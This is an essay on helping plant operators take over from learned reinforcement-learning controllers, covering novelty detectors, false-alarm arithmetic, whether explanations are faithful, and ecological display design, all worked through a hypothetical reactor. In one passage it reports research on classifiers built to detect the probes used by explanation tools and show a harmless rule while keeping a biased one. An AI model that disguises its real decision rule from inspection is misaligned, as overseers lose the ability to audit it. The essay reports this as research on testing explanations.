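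For a learned controller, the reference data have to be the states the policy trained on. Many plants would naturally use their own history instead. If the cooling water warms by 8 °C every August, that history includes the warming, so T² stays low even though the policy has never trained on a forecast of such warming.

T² also assumes that the data form a single cloud. If the training data cover one product made at 140 °C and another at 148 °C, T² is lowest near 144 °C, where the reactor never ran. Neither statistic measures whether the policy responds correctly, so T² is 21 whether the policy makes the right cut or none.

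### Intervals around a prediction

Conformal prediction puts a band around a forecast. Engineers set aside some records when they fit the plant model f, then measure its errors |y_i − f(x_i)| on them. If 95% of the errors are no larger than q, the display draws f(x) ± q. The band will contain the true value about 95% of the time if new states come from the same conditions as those records. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses such bands to trigger a safety override when the worst path inside them would break a requirement.

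Suppose q is 0.6 °C for the reactor's settled temperature. After the correct feed cut, the display shows 150 ± 0.6 °C, and the operator can see that the temperature may exceed the limit. But the ±0.6 °C comes from records with no more than 5 °C of warming, and it stays the same at 8 °C. A plant model fitted to those records may level off just as the policy does. It would then predict 149 ± 0.6 °C with the feed uncut, entirely below the limit, while the real reactor heads for 152 °C.

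This failure is common in engineering data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven datasets. In familiar conditions, the conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. In conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, the intervals from the 11 methods that always give one contained, on average, only 40% to 75% of the true values.

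The remaining method gives more weight to records that resemble the new conditions and gives no prediction when too few do. On average, it gave no prediction for 85% of the unfamiliar points. That rose to 95% in the test most like the reactor, where models trained on a power plant's cooler hours had to predict its hottest quarter. "No reliable prediction" would be a useful message on a console, but the method calculates its weights from a batch of readings taken in the new conditions, which a display won't have in the first few minutes. It also can't detect when a plant responds differently at familiar readings.

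*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) likewise says that the difficulty of measuring how far conditions have shifted has held back practical use. The controller can also cause a shift. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out that a closed-loop policy can change the distribution of prediction errors. Engineers should therefore recalibrate the band whenever they retrain the policy.

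### Disagreement between policies

Engineers can test whether a controller's choice of action is unstable by training several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and comparing the actions they choose. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) does this for laboratory robots. Its networks learn from expert demonstrations, the robot carries out the average of their actions, and the variance among those actions is used to measure uncertainty.

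Suppose five reactor policies respond to the 8 °C forecast with feed cuts of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 t/h. The standard deviation of the cuts is 0.21 t/h. At 5 °C it would be zero, because all five policies would leave the feed unchanged. The display should list the five cuts as well as their spread. Applying the average cut, 0.3 t/h, would let the reactor reach 150.8 °C, even though the two policies that chose 0.5 t/h were right.

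All five policies could also level off at 5 °C. They would then all make no cut, the spread would be zero, and the reactor would reach 152 °C. Lawal and colleagues explain that the members of a neural ensemble may diverge or agree outside their training data, so disagreement reveals novelty only when they happen to diverge. In their tests, ensemble intervals tended to be wider where the errors were larger, but not by enough, so coverage fell from 96% in familiar conditions to 60% in unfamiliar ones.

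*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures how often pairs of networks agree and are both wrong. This calculation requires the right answers, so a console can't run it live. Engineers could run a similar test in advance by training the reactor policies only on warming below 4 °C and then checking their moves between 4 and 5 °C.

### Detectors built for reinforcement learning

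A detector can also predict each next state with a plant model, as a rollout does, and raise a flag when the actual state is improbable given the prediction. This would catch a fouled cooling valve while every reading was still ordinary. It can miss an unfamiliar state if the plant responds as predicted, as the reactor might at 8 °C.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. When each threshold was set to catch 95% of the faulty time steps, the best detector, which predicts the next state, also flagged 38% of normal steps. Ensemble disagreement flagged 64%, and Mahalanobis distance, the calculation behind T², flagged 74%. Noisy or missing sensor readings were easy to detect, but when readings arrived late, even the best detector flagged 85% of normal steps. With a stricter threshold meant to avoid false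 alarms, the detector that did best overall took an average of 272 steps to react, out of a possible 334.

The same team (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew) did better in a later study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used six simulated control and game tasks. Their new detector caught 95% of faulty steps and wrongly flagged 12.8% of normal ones. Much of the gain came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which makes warnings more accurate but delays them. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat heavier detectors on standard RL tests with only two statistics and about 600 times less computation. One statistic is an average over a whole episode, so a plant that runs continuously would need a rolling window instead.

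Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, switches control of simulated power distribution networks from an RL controller to a conventional optimiser when several value functions disagree too much about a move. Zhang sets the switching threshold using test states where the policy did clearly worse than a reference policy, so the warning is tied to poor control and not just to novelty. However, the optimiser reads the same state as the RL controller, so it offers little protection against false sensor readings.

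In a separate detection test, thresholds that caught 95% of abnormal simulated days also flagged 5.8–7.8% of normal ones, depending on the number of value functions. Mahalanobis distance flagged 8.4% of normal days, and a simple nearest-neighbour check flagged 6.0%. A plant could reasonably start with one of the simpler methods.

### One real flag in 160

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a detector runs often. At a 1% rate, a detector that runs every minute produces about 14 false alarms a day, or 144 in ten days. If a real excursion comes once in ten days and the detector catches 90% of them, only about one flag in 160 is real. At 12.8%, the rate for the best detector in the six-task study, there would be 184 false alarms a day.

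A persistence rule triggers a warning only after several flags in a row. Vyas and Mercangöz require three consecutive samples. The rule prevents more false alarms when false flags are isolated than when they arrive in runs. The table assumes that every rule still catches 90% of real excursions.

| Rule | False alarms in ten days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One flag, 1% false-alarm rate | 144 | 0.6% |
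| One flag, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 14.4 | 6% |
| Three flags in a row, errors independent | 0.014 | 98% |
| Three flags in a row, errors in ten-minute runs | 14.4 | 6% |

Plant readings change slowly, so a state that looks odd this minute will probably look odd in the next. The last row is therefore more realistic than the third. Engineers should count false episodes in several months of recorded data before they trust a persistence rule. The rule also delays the warning. The third flag comes two minutes after the first, and without any action the reactor passes 150 °C in seven minutes.

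A graded indicator can show unusual readings without triggering an alarm for each one. The console could plot T² over time with its limit marked and name the variable that contributes most to it. An audible alarm would sound only when T² stays high and the predicted path approaches a limit, since alarm standards reserve alarms for conditions that need a response.

### What drivers did with uncertainty displays

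The experiments with people come from automated driving, where takeovers last seconds and the driver can see the road. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 people in a driving simulator with fog of varying density. In one of the two conditions, a display showed a beating heart that sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as visibility fell. When the automation failed, drivers with the display took over more safely, and their trust matched the conditions better. They also reported a higher workload and did worse on their other task. The heartbeat followed the fog exactly, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when most warnings are false.

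*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) found that an uncertainty symbol left drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed. Drivers with the symbol also knew more about the system's fallibility and trusted it more. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) found, in an online simulation with 60 people, that participants gave higher ratings for preparedness and notice time when an alert came before the takeover request. Such ratings are weaker evidence of a benefit than safer takeovers.

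Displaying uncertainty can also distract from the task. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluated three designs for drivers who were doing another task on a head-up display. Seeing Machines' *Evaluating Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving* reports that showing uncertainty alone may reduce attention to driving and lead people to misjudge the situation. Showing uncertainty and also interrupting the other task looked more promising. A small indicator in the corner of a screen may likewise not be enough for an operator watching several units.

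### What the operator should do

A warning helps with a takeover only if the operator knows what to do next. Switching the controller off is not always safe, because the operator may then have to make the feed cut by hand. The operator can often keep the controller running and restrict its actions, for example by lowering the feed ceiling.

| Warning | First check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast warming 8 °C, trained up to 5 °C | Confirm the forecast with the cooling-tower operator, and check for a feed cut of 0.5 t/h | Leave the controller on if it made the cut; otherwise lower the feed ceiling to 9.5 t/h |
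| Thermometers disagree | Compare both with a third instrument | Switch to a fallback controller that doesn't use the faulty one |
| Predicted temperature 150 ± 0.6 °C | See how far the band crosses the limit | Cut the feed by a further 0.15 t/h |
| Five policies propose cuts from 0 to 0.5 t/h | Find the cut that keeps the predicted temperature within the limit | Set the feed to 9.5 t/h and switch to the fallback controller |

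Engineers have to work out these responses before the warning appears, and some warnings will have no good response. In four scenarios where the condenser in their simulated plant lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the individual operator-level actions they tested led to a recovery. In such cases, the display should direct the operator to the shutdown procedure while there is still time to follow it.

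## How can one tell whether an explanation gives the controller's real reasons?

An operator who acts on a displayed reason assumes that it is true. Suppose the network cuts the reactor's feed by 0.5 t/h and the display gives the warm-water forecast as the reason. The cooling-tower operator then phones to say the forecast was wrong, so the reactor operator takes over and restores the feed to 10 t/h. But if the network was responding to a drop in coolant flow that required the whole cut, the temperature climbs to 152 °C.

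In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. This display confused the two. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. So when seven experts gave Hierarchical Causal Abduction's MPC explanations 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy, they were rating plausibility.

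Bezold and colleagues relied on plausibility too when they used physically sensible SHAP charts to support deploying their compressed-air controller. They also treated the broad agreement between SHAP and gradients as robust evidence. But they applied both methods to the network in randomly generated states, so both could be wrong in the same way.

Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation gives the system's real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights reflected how the system worked.

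### How a false reason comes to look right

An explanation fitted to a model's outputs can match them while using different factors from the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the formula could have matched the scores even if COMPAS never used race. In the reactor, if warm-water forecasts nearly always arrive in the afternoon, a surrogate based on the forecast and one based on the clock will both match the controller's outputs, even if the controller uses only one of the two.

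Methods that alter a model's inputs have a different weakness. Many of the altered inputs look nothing like real data, so a model can detect them and treat them differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that judged real records by race or gender alone. When a classifier detected the altered records that LIME and SHAP use, it switched to a harmless rule based on one irrelevant feature. The table shows how often the attack kept race or gender from being ranked as the top feature, and how often the disguised classifier still made the original biased decision.

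| Data | LIME fooled | Biased decision kept | SHAP fooled | Biased decision kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending risk | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Violent crime by community | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool because the disguise changed up to a quarter of the decisions. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) tries to resist the attack. A control supplier has little motive to disguise a controller this way, but a network can produce a similar result by accident if an attribution method queries it in states the plant never reaches.

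People can also read a reason into an explanation because they expect to find it there, even though the method did not produce it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In 11 papers on reinforcement learning, they found 46 claims based on such maps, only three of which were backed by further experimental evidence.

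Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the map highlighted a gap in the wall, as if the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the wall sideways, the highlight grew stronger or weaker depending on the gap's position. In the maze game Amidar, the map highlighted the displayed score. Falsifying the score in four ways reduced the agent's reward by different amounts but hardly changed the highlighting. The map also seemed to highlight enemies close to the player, but moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on it.

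These experiments covered two games and one type of agent. They show that people drew conclusions the maps couldn't support, not that the maps misreported the network's sensitivity to pixels. People can make the same mistake with a bar chart for a plant. A tall bar for the cooling valve is consistent with the controller cutting the feed because cooling was running out, but the network might be using the valve position only to tell summer from winter.

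### Newer tests on learned policies

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still typically inspect a few maps from one agent by eye, and identifies only two studies that analysed such maps systematically.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of agents whose goals were known. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

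| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

When people saw the saliency map, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with how accurately they answered. The maps may still have been faithful, because a map can correctly show which pixels matter without revealing the goal. The two explanations that did best both show what happens next, which suggests that predicted paths are better than attribution bars for telling an operator what a controller is trying to do.

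Some newer methods still judge fidelity by how well an explanation predicts behaviour. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) use recorded games to build a graph of causes and effects, such as links between the numbers of different units in a strategy game. They sensibly test fidelity separately from usefulness, which they explored in interviews with experts. But they infer the graph from recordings and assume that the recorded features include every common cause, so it can predict well without showing which inputs the agent used.

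*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) replaces one type of input to a robot policy during one phase of a task, then lets the robot continue from the resulting state. This measures how much the input contributes to finishing the task, which can differ from its effect on the next move. In the reactor, hiding the forecast immediately removes the 0.5 t/h feed cut. If the simulation continues and the water really warms, the policy doesn't start cutting the feed until the temperature has passed 150 °C. The operator can see from this second result that the forecast lets the policy cut the feed earlier.

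An explanation can also identify the inputs that matter but get the direction of their effects wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of changing 116 internal features of a language model. With a simple linear model, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effects and about zero for their direction. Nobody has shown that this happens in controllers, but an operator who learns that a measurement matters also needs to know whether it makes the controller open or close the valve.

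### Tests a plant could run

The most direct test is to change the input that the explanation cites and see whether the controller's move changes. Bezold and colleagues did this by varying the demand forecast while holding the pressure fixed. Engineers can test the reactor's controller the same way by holding the temperature at 146 °C and the valve at 96%, the values read just before the move, and running the policy on a range of cooling-water forecasts.

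Suppose training covered forecast warming of up to 10 °C. The table compares the reactor's actual rule with two other policies that a network might have learned. One cuts the feed by 0.5 t/h whenever the forecast warming exceeds 5 °C. The other makes the same cut every summer afternoon, regardless of the forecast.

| Forecast warming | Actual rule | Fixed cut above 5 °C | Afternoon cut |
|---|---|---|---|
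| 0 °C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 t/h |
| 4 °C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 t/h |
| 6 °C | 0 | 0.5 t/h | 0.5 t/h |
| 7 °C | 0.25 t/h | 0.5 t/h | 0.5 t/h |
| 8 °C | 0.5 t/h | 0.5 t/h | 0.5 t/h |
| 10 °C | 1.0 t/h | 0.5 t/h | 0.5 t/h |

At 8 °C, all three policies make the same feed cut, and the forecast is a plausible reason for each. Setting the forecast to zero reveals which policy follows the clock, because that policy still cuts the feed. It would be dangerous at night. If the water warmed by 8 °C at three in the morning, operators used to seeing the forecast given as the reason would expect a feed cut, but the policy would not make one, and the reactor would pass 150 °C in 11 minutes even with the valve fully open.

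The policy with the fixed cut passes the check at zero but fails it at 10 °C, where its cut would leave the reactor at 152 °C. The forecast triggers the cut, but the policy doesn't size the cut to keep the reactor within the limit. Engineers should therefore test values both above and below the current one, and the display should show only what the sweep confirmed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a fair test of this kind. The explanation must predict the effect of each change within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Changing only the forecast meets the second condition, because a new forecast can arrive while every other reading stays the same, but changing only the temperature often does not.

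The result also depends on what the test measures. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures disagree about the reactor if the baseline is the ordinary day from the Shapley example:

- Comprehensiveness removes the stated input and measures how much of the output disappears. Without the forecast, the whole cut disappears, which is a perfect score.
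- Sufficiency keeps only the stated input and measures how much of the output is lost. With the forecast at 8 °C but the temperature and valve at their ordinary values, the policy makes no cut, which is the worst possible score.

Both results are correct, because the cut needed all three inputs together. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the test has to fit the explanation's claim. "Without the forecast, the feed would have stayed at 10 t/h" should be tested for comprehensiveness. Because the right test depends on the claim, general rankings of methods are less reliable. *XRL-Bench* (2024) found SHAP and gradient methods the most faithful on RL tasks with tables of measurements, but it scored every method under two definitions of importance and kept the better result. Checking that the bars add up to the move can't replace these tests, because some methods pass that check by design, as Sarpong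 and Commey point out.

When the display gives a limit as the reason for a move, and the controller can respond to a new limit, engineers can relax that limit and re-solve. Running this test on several months of stored moves would show how often the stated limit was the real reason.

Similar states should also get similar explanations. If a 0.1 °C change in temperature switches the main reason for the cut from the forecast to the clock, at least one of the two explanations is suspect. A sudden change can still be genuine. When the forecast rises from 5.9 °C to 6.1 °C, the reactor's rule makes nearly the same move, but the forecast's gradient jumps from zero to 0.25 t/h per degree because the rule has started to cut the feed.

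Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a deeper reason to check nearby states. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. They prove that a gradient at a single point fails this test if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function can bend sharply just beyond that point. SHAP also fails if the model could be a decision tree of any size. An explanation becomes informative when the model is known to be simple or smooth, or when the explanation holds over a whole region. "Each extra degree of forecast warming cuts the feed by 0.25 t/h, between 6 and 10 °C" is therefore far more useful than the same rate for the present state alone.

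Finally, engineers can test the explanation method on a controller whose rule they already know. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP and LIME recover the coefficients of linear functions, so success on a linear rule is weak evidence that the method works on a network. A better test would include a threshold like the reactor's and an input that the controller ignores but that usually moves with one it uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) suggests training a second model on scrambled labels and checking that its explanations differ from the original's. Similarly, a plant could train a second policy on randomly shuffled forecasts. If the method gives the forecast as much weight as it did for the original policy, it isn't describing what the second policy learned.

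### Drop after-the-fact explanation, or test it?

Rudin thinks engineers should use interpretable models for high-stakes uses instead of trying to explain black boxes. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that always matched the network could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the network 90% of the time, the user doesn't know when it is wrong. Engineers also have to troubleshoot both the network and the explanation.

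She also calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful, named features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

Rudin's argument may carry over to plant measurements, but her evidence concerns predictions, and results in control are mixed. The learned operating recipes for the polymerisation reactor were readable and broke no limits, while the linear rules distilled from the walking robot's network scored 28% lower than the network. Jacovi and Goldberg add that claims of readability also need testing. A readable rule on the screen gives the wrong reason if a safety filter changes the move before it reaches the valve.

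Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an approximate explanation can still help people predict a system and catch its mistakes. They cite a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. They acknowledge contrary evidence, including a study in which empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares such explanations to scientific models, which simplify but remain useful as long as people know where they are inaccurate.

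That condition is hard to meet in a takeover. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but an operator with 11 minutes before the reactor reaches its limit has little time to question a stated reason. Software can do some of the checking. Rerunning a policy on a few altered forecasts takes a fraction of a second, so the display could do this before it shows the forecast as a reason. This partly answers Rudin's objection that nobody knows which explanations are wrong, though the check covers only the changes engineers thought to try.

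The sensible choice for a plant is a readable controller wherever one performs nearly as well, and tested explanations elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful explanations are in different regions of the input space, since a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. For example, the forecast might pass the test as a reason in 97 of 100 warm-water cases during steady running, but in only 60 of 100 during start-up. The display could then give reasons during steady running and show only the predicted temperature and the remaining valve travel during start-up. The operator can use those two values without knowing why the controller acted.

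## How can the controller be shown within a display of the plant itself?

Predicted temperature and remaining valve travel are facts about the plant, so they stay useful after a controller trips. Ecological interface design (EID) builds a whole display from such facts, showing the plant's purposes, physical laws and limits so that operators can see what the plant can and can't do. EID began as a way to display plants, and its designers still disagree about how to include an automatic controller.

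### From sensor readings to a heat balance

Most control-room screens give every sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, compare this to tying your shoes with two robot arms, a keyboard and 15 meters that show the coordinates of the arms, the laces and the shoe. You would have all the data, but a snapped lace would be very hard to notice. They propose displaying the relationships that matter for the task, which they find by describing the plant at five levels, called the abstraction hierarchy.

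| Level | In the reactor |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Process as much feed as possible and keep the vessel below 150 °C |
| Abstract function | Balances of heat and mass |
| General function | Feeding, reacting, cooling |
| Physical process | A cooling valve with 4 percentage points of travel left, a feed pump |
| Physical form | Where the valve and pump are and what they look like |

An operator can read up the hierarchy to see why the controller acted and down it to see how a goal is achieved. For example, the controller cuts the feed to reduce the heat of reaction, which brings the heat balance closer to zero and so keeps the vessel below its limit. To do the same by hand, the operator can read down from the heat balance to cooling and feeding, and then to the valve and pump.

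The heat balance is the heat the reaction produces minus the heat that leaves the reactor. The difference warms the contents, so the display can give the balance in degrees per minute. When the cooling water warms by 8 °C, the example reactor starts to heat up at 0.8 °C per minute. Opening the valve fully lowers this rate by 0.2 and reducing the feed lowers it by another 0.2, which leaves 0.4. Hotter contents lose more heat to the water, so the remaining imbalance falls to zero as the temperature reaches 150 °C. The heat balance shows that something has changed at the start, while the thermometer still reads 146 °C.

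The balance can also reveal faults. If the valve sticks at 96% while the controller's signal says 100%, the contents warm at 0.6 °C a minute instead of 0.4. The display would reveal this only if it calculated the cooling from the water's measured flow and temperatures rather than from the valve signal. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that conservation laws hold however the equipment fails, so operators can reason from them in situations nobody planned for. But they also write that "you have to trust the designer", since the screen contains only the relationships that someone thought to include.

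### Limits as the edge of a region

The psychologist James Gibson described a driver's "field of safe travel" as the area of road the car can enter without hitting anything. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) adapts the idea to aircraft displays, where the boundaries include terrain and the limits of the aircraft's performance.

The reactor's region fits on a chart with valve opening v along the bottom and feed F up the side. With the water 8 °C warmer, the reactor settles at or below 150 °C if

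F ≤ 9.5 − 0.125(100 − v).

The feed limit of 10 t/h and the end of the valve's travel form two more edges. When the forecast arrives, the sloping edge drops by 2 t/h, and the reactor, at 96% and 10 t/h, goes from 1 t/h below it to 1 t/h above it. The controller then moves the reactor to 100% and 9.5 t/h, the corner of the new region with the highest feed. An operator can see this without knowing anything about neural networks.

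The chart shows where the reactor will settle but not how soon it will cross a limit. Gibson dealt with the same problem in his drawing by marking the car's minimum stopping distance inside the safe field. The reactor's display could print the time left before it crosses the limit, which is seven minutes if nobody acts.

Vicente and Rasmussen want one display to support skilled action, rule-following and reasoning. A practised operator could drag the reactor's point back inside the region almost without thinking. A less practised one could follow a rule, such as opening the valve when the point crosses the edge and then cutting the feed. If a cooling pump fails in a way that no procedure covers, the operator can use the heat balance to work out how much feed the remaining cooling can support. Dragging the point would need extra control software, because one movement on the screen has to produce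 two actions in the plant. In Vicente and Rasmussen's own prototype, operators can see every level of the hierarchy but can act only on individual components.

A display's layout can also affect how easily people find faults. In *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, Upton, Doherty and O'Regan redesigned a chart of 300 sensor readings from a semiconductor factory. The old chart plotted every reading on a common scale, where symbols could hide one another. The new one put machines and measurements in a grid. Twenty people with no knowledge of the process generally found faults faster and made fewer errors with the grid, although both charts used the same data.

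### Three places to put the controller

The abstraction hierarchy describes what the plant can do. Vicente and Rasmussen deliberately leave out whoever or whatever is controlling it, which lets operators choose their own way of reaching a goal. In an automated plant, however, this means the hierarchy omits the automatic controller, which operators spend most of the shift supervising.

One solution is to display the plant and draw the controller's moves and limits on it. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) does this for a cruise control that keeps a car at a set gap from the one ahead but can use only a third of the car's braking power. The display is a yellow shape on a small screen that moves down as the gap shortens, grows taller as the time to collision falls and grows wider as the closing speed rises. The shape is a triangle while the driver is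 catching up and a trapezoid when the car ahead is pulling away. Dashed lines mark a gap of 1.5 seconds and the point where the cruise control has no braking left. The shape describes the road and would mean the same with the cruise control off, while the braking lines describe the controller.

On the reactor's chart, an arrow from the old point to the new one would show the move. A dashed line could mark the limit of the controller's training. If training covered forecasts of up to 5 °C of warming, the line would be drawn where the sloping edge lies for a 5 °C forecast. With 8 °C forecast, the actual edge is 0.75 t/h below the line, so the operator can see that the controller is in conditions its training didn't cover.

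Another solution treats the controller as an object with its own purposes, functions and parts. An automatic camera has been a test case for this analysis. A hierarchy of the camera's automatic parts shows which component serves which purpose, and a description of the task shows how the camera's actions alternate with the photographer's. For the reactor, the display would show the controller's goal (to maximize feed while keeping the vessel at or below 150 °C), the inputs it reads, the safety filter that can change its moves and the fallback controller that replaces it. Lines would connect these to the valve and the feed.

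Some direct evidence supports adding the controller's goals to the display. In a partly automated process simulation, people performed significantly better with an ecological display that also showed the automatic controllers' goals and means than with a standard ecological display. Goals are harder to display accurately for a learned controller, because engineers know what reward they trained it on but may not know what it learned. A display based on the training reward would show the same goal for a policy that cuts the feed every summer afternoon as for one that responds to the forecast.

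Even a conventional controller can be hard to place in the hierarchy. *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, analysed an automatic flight control system that was based on the same energy constraints as a display for pilots. The analysis was still "not straightforward" and required a new interpretation of the hierarchy's levels. A neural network that follows no written principle would presumably be harder to place.

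Van Paassen and colleagues describe a related approach for unmanned vehicles, in which each added layer of automation makes the functions beneath it less relevant to the operator's display. This suits someone who only sets the mission, but it would be a mistake in a plant where the operator may have to take over, because the cooling valve becomes relevant again as soon as the controller trips.

The remaining solution is a separate panel, much like the agent panels that researchers have tried in nuclear simulators. It is the easiest to install because the existing screens don't change. *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces* uses control theory to set out distinctions that such interfaces should make, and finds that some designs in nuclear plants don't make them. In the reactor, a panel should at least distinguish the temperature from its limit, and the valve position the controller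 requested from the position the valve reached. But the operator still has to work out what a feed of 9.5 t/h means for the vessel.

| Design | Reactor screen after the move | What an operator could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moves drawn on the plant | Region, heat balance and an arrow ending at the corner | Why the controller chose this point over another safe one |
| Controller as an object | The same, plus its goal, inputs, filter and fallback | Whether the policy learned the stated goal |
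| Separate panel | "On. Valve 100%, feed 9.5 t/h, forecast +8 °C" | How the two moves keep the temperature within its limit |

For takeovers, the best starting point is to draw the controller's moves on the plant display, because the display still works without the controller. A small panel can add information missing from that display, such as whether the learned controller or its fallback is running.

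### Experiments with operators and drivers

None of the main experiments on ecological displays used a learned controller. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) had the most realistic plant. Six licensed crews from a boiling-water reactor worked on a full simulator of their own type of plant. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators. Each crew ran six scenarios with three kinds of display: computer versions of the original wall panels, an improved version with small trend plots and graphics, and the ecological displays. The plant's procedures could resolve the fault in only half the scenarios.

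A process expert scored the operators on actions that experts had agreed on in advance. The ecological displays clearly helped operators notice unanticipated faults before the first alarm. They made little difference to noticing faults that the procedures covered, or to performance after the alarm, when operators had 30 to 40 minutes to bring the plant under control.

EID's theory predicted a benefit in that later phase too. Lau and colleagues suggest two plausible explanations for the result: much of the work after an alarm consisted of carrying out decisions already made, and all three displays had the same old-fashioned controls. The result still suggests that an ecological display may help operators more with recognising that they need to take over than with the work that follows.

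The study is small. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators found each period, but those ratings depended on the display, so the adjustment may have removed part of a real effect or exaggerated one.

Results after a fault were better in a petrochemical simulator, where professional operators finished trials faster and made fewer control moves with ecological displays than with their usual screens. Their diagnoses improved only when the display also included information from an analysis of their tasks. A display of the reactor's heat balance may therefore also need to show the steps for a safe takeover.

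Seppelt and Lee's experiment more closely resembles a takeover, because an automatic controller was running and reached its limits. Twenty-four drivers used a simulator, with cruise control available in half of the conditions. Only one of the two groups had the display. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could.

Drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently, and had no collisions, while the other group had five. Nobody had told the drivers which quantities moved the shape or what the dashed lines meant, so the display must have been fairly easy to learn from. It also helped them keep a steady gap when they drove without the cruise control, which supports building displays around the road or plant instead of the controller.

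However, when Seppelt and Lee sorted the interventions by type, drivers with the display had made 18 of the most dangerous type in traffic, with about 1.4 seconds left before a collision, and drivers without it had made 17. The display also made no significant difference when rain blinded the cruise control's sensor, though drivers rarely used the cruise control in rain, so the data were limited. Finally, comparing the display with no display can't show that the ecological design was responsible for any benefit, since a plain number for the gap might also have helped.

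### Do such displays build expertise?

A display that keeps the plant's physics visible might slow the loss of operators' manual skill. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) tested part of this idea at Delft, using an air traffic control task. Sixteen students learned five standard ways of keeping two aircraft apart. Half trained with a diagram that shows, for one aircraft, every combination of speed and heading that would bring it too close to another. The diagram makes it obvious, for example, why a slow aircraft should pass behind a fast one. On the second day, all the students took a test on an ordinary radar screen, without the diagram.

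With one outlier excluded from each group, the groups did not differ significantly in recognising conflicts or choosing solutions. But the students who had trained with the diagram sent aircraft on shorter detours in four of the five types of conflict. Two evaluators classified what the students said while working, and found that those who had trained with the diagram weighed options against wider goals in 11 of 35 trials, compared with 4 of 35 for the others. The diagram group also tended to be slower, though not significantly.

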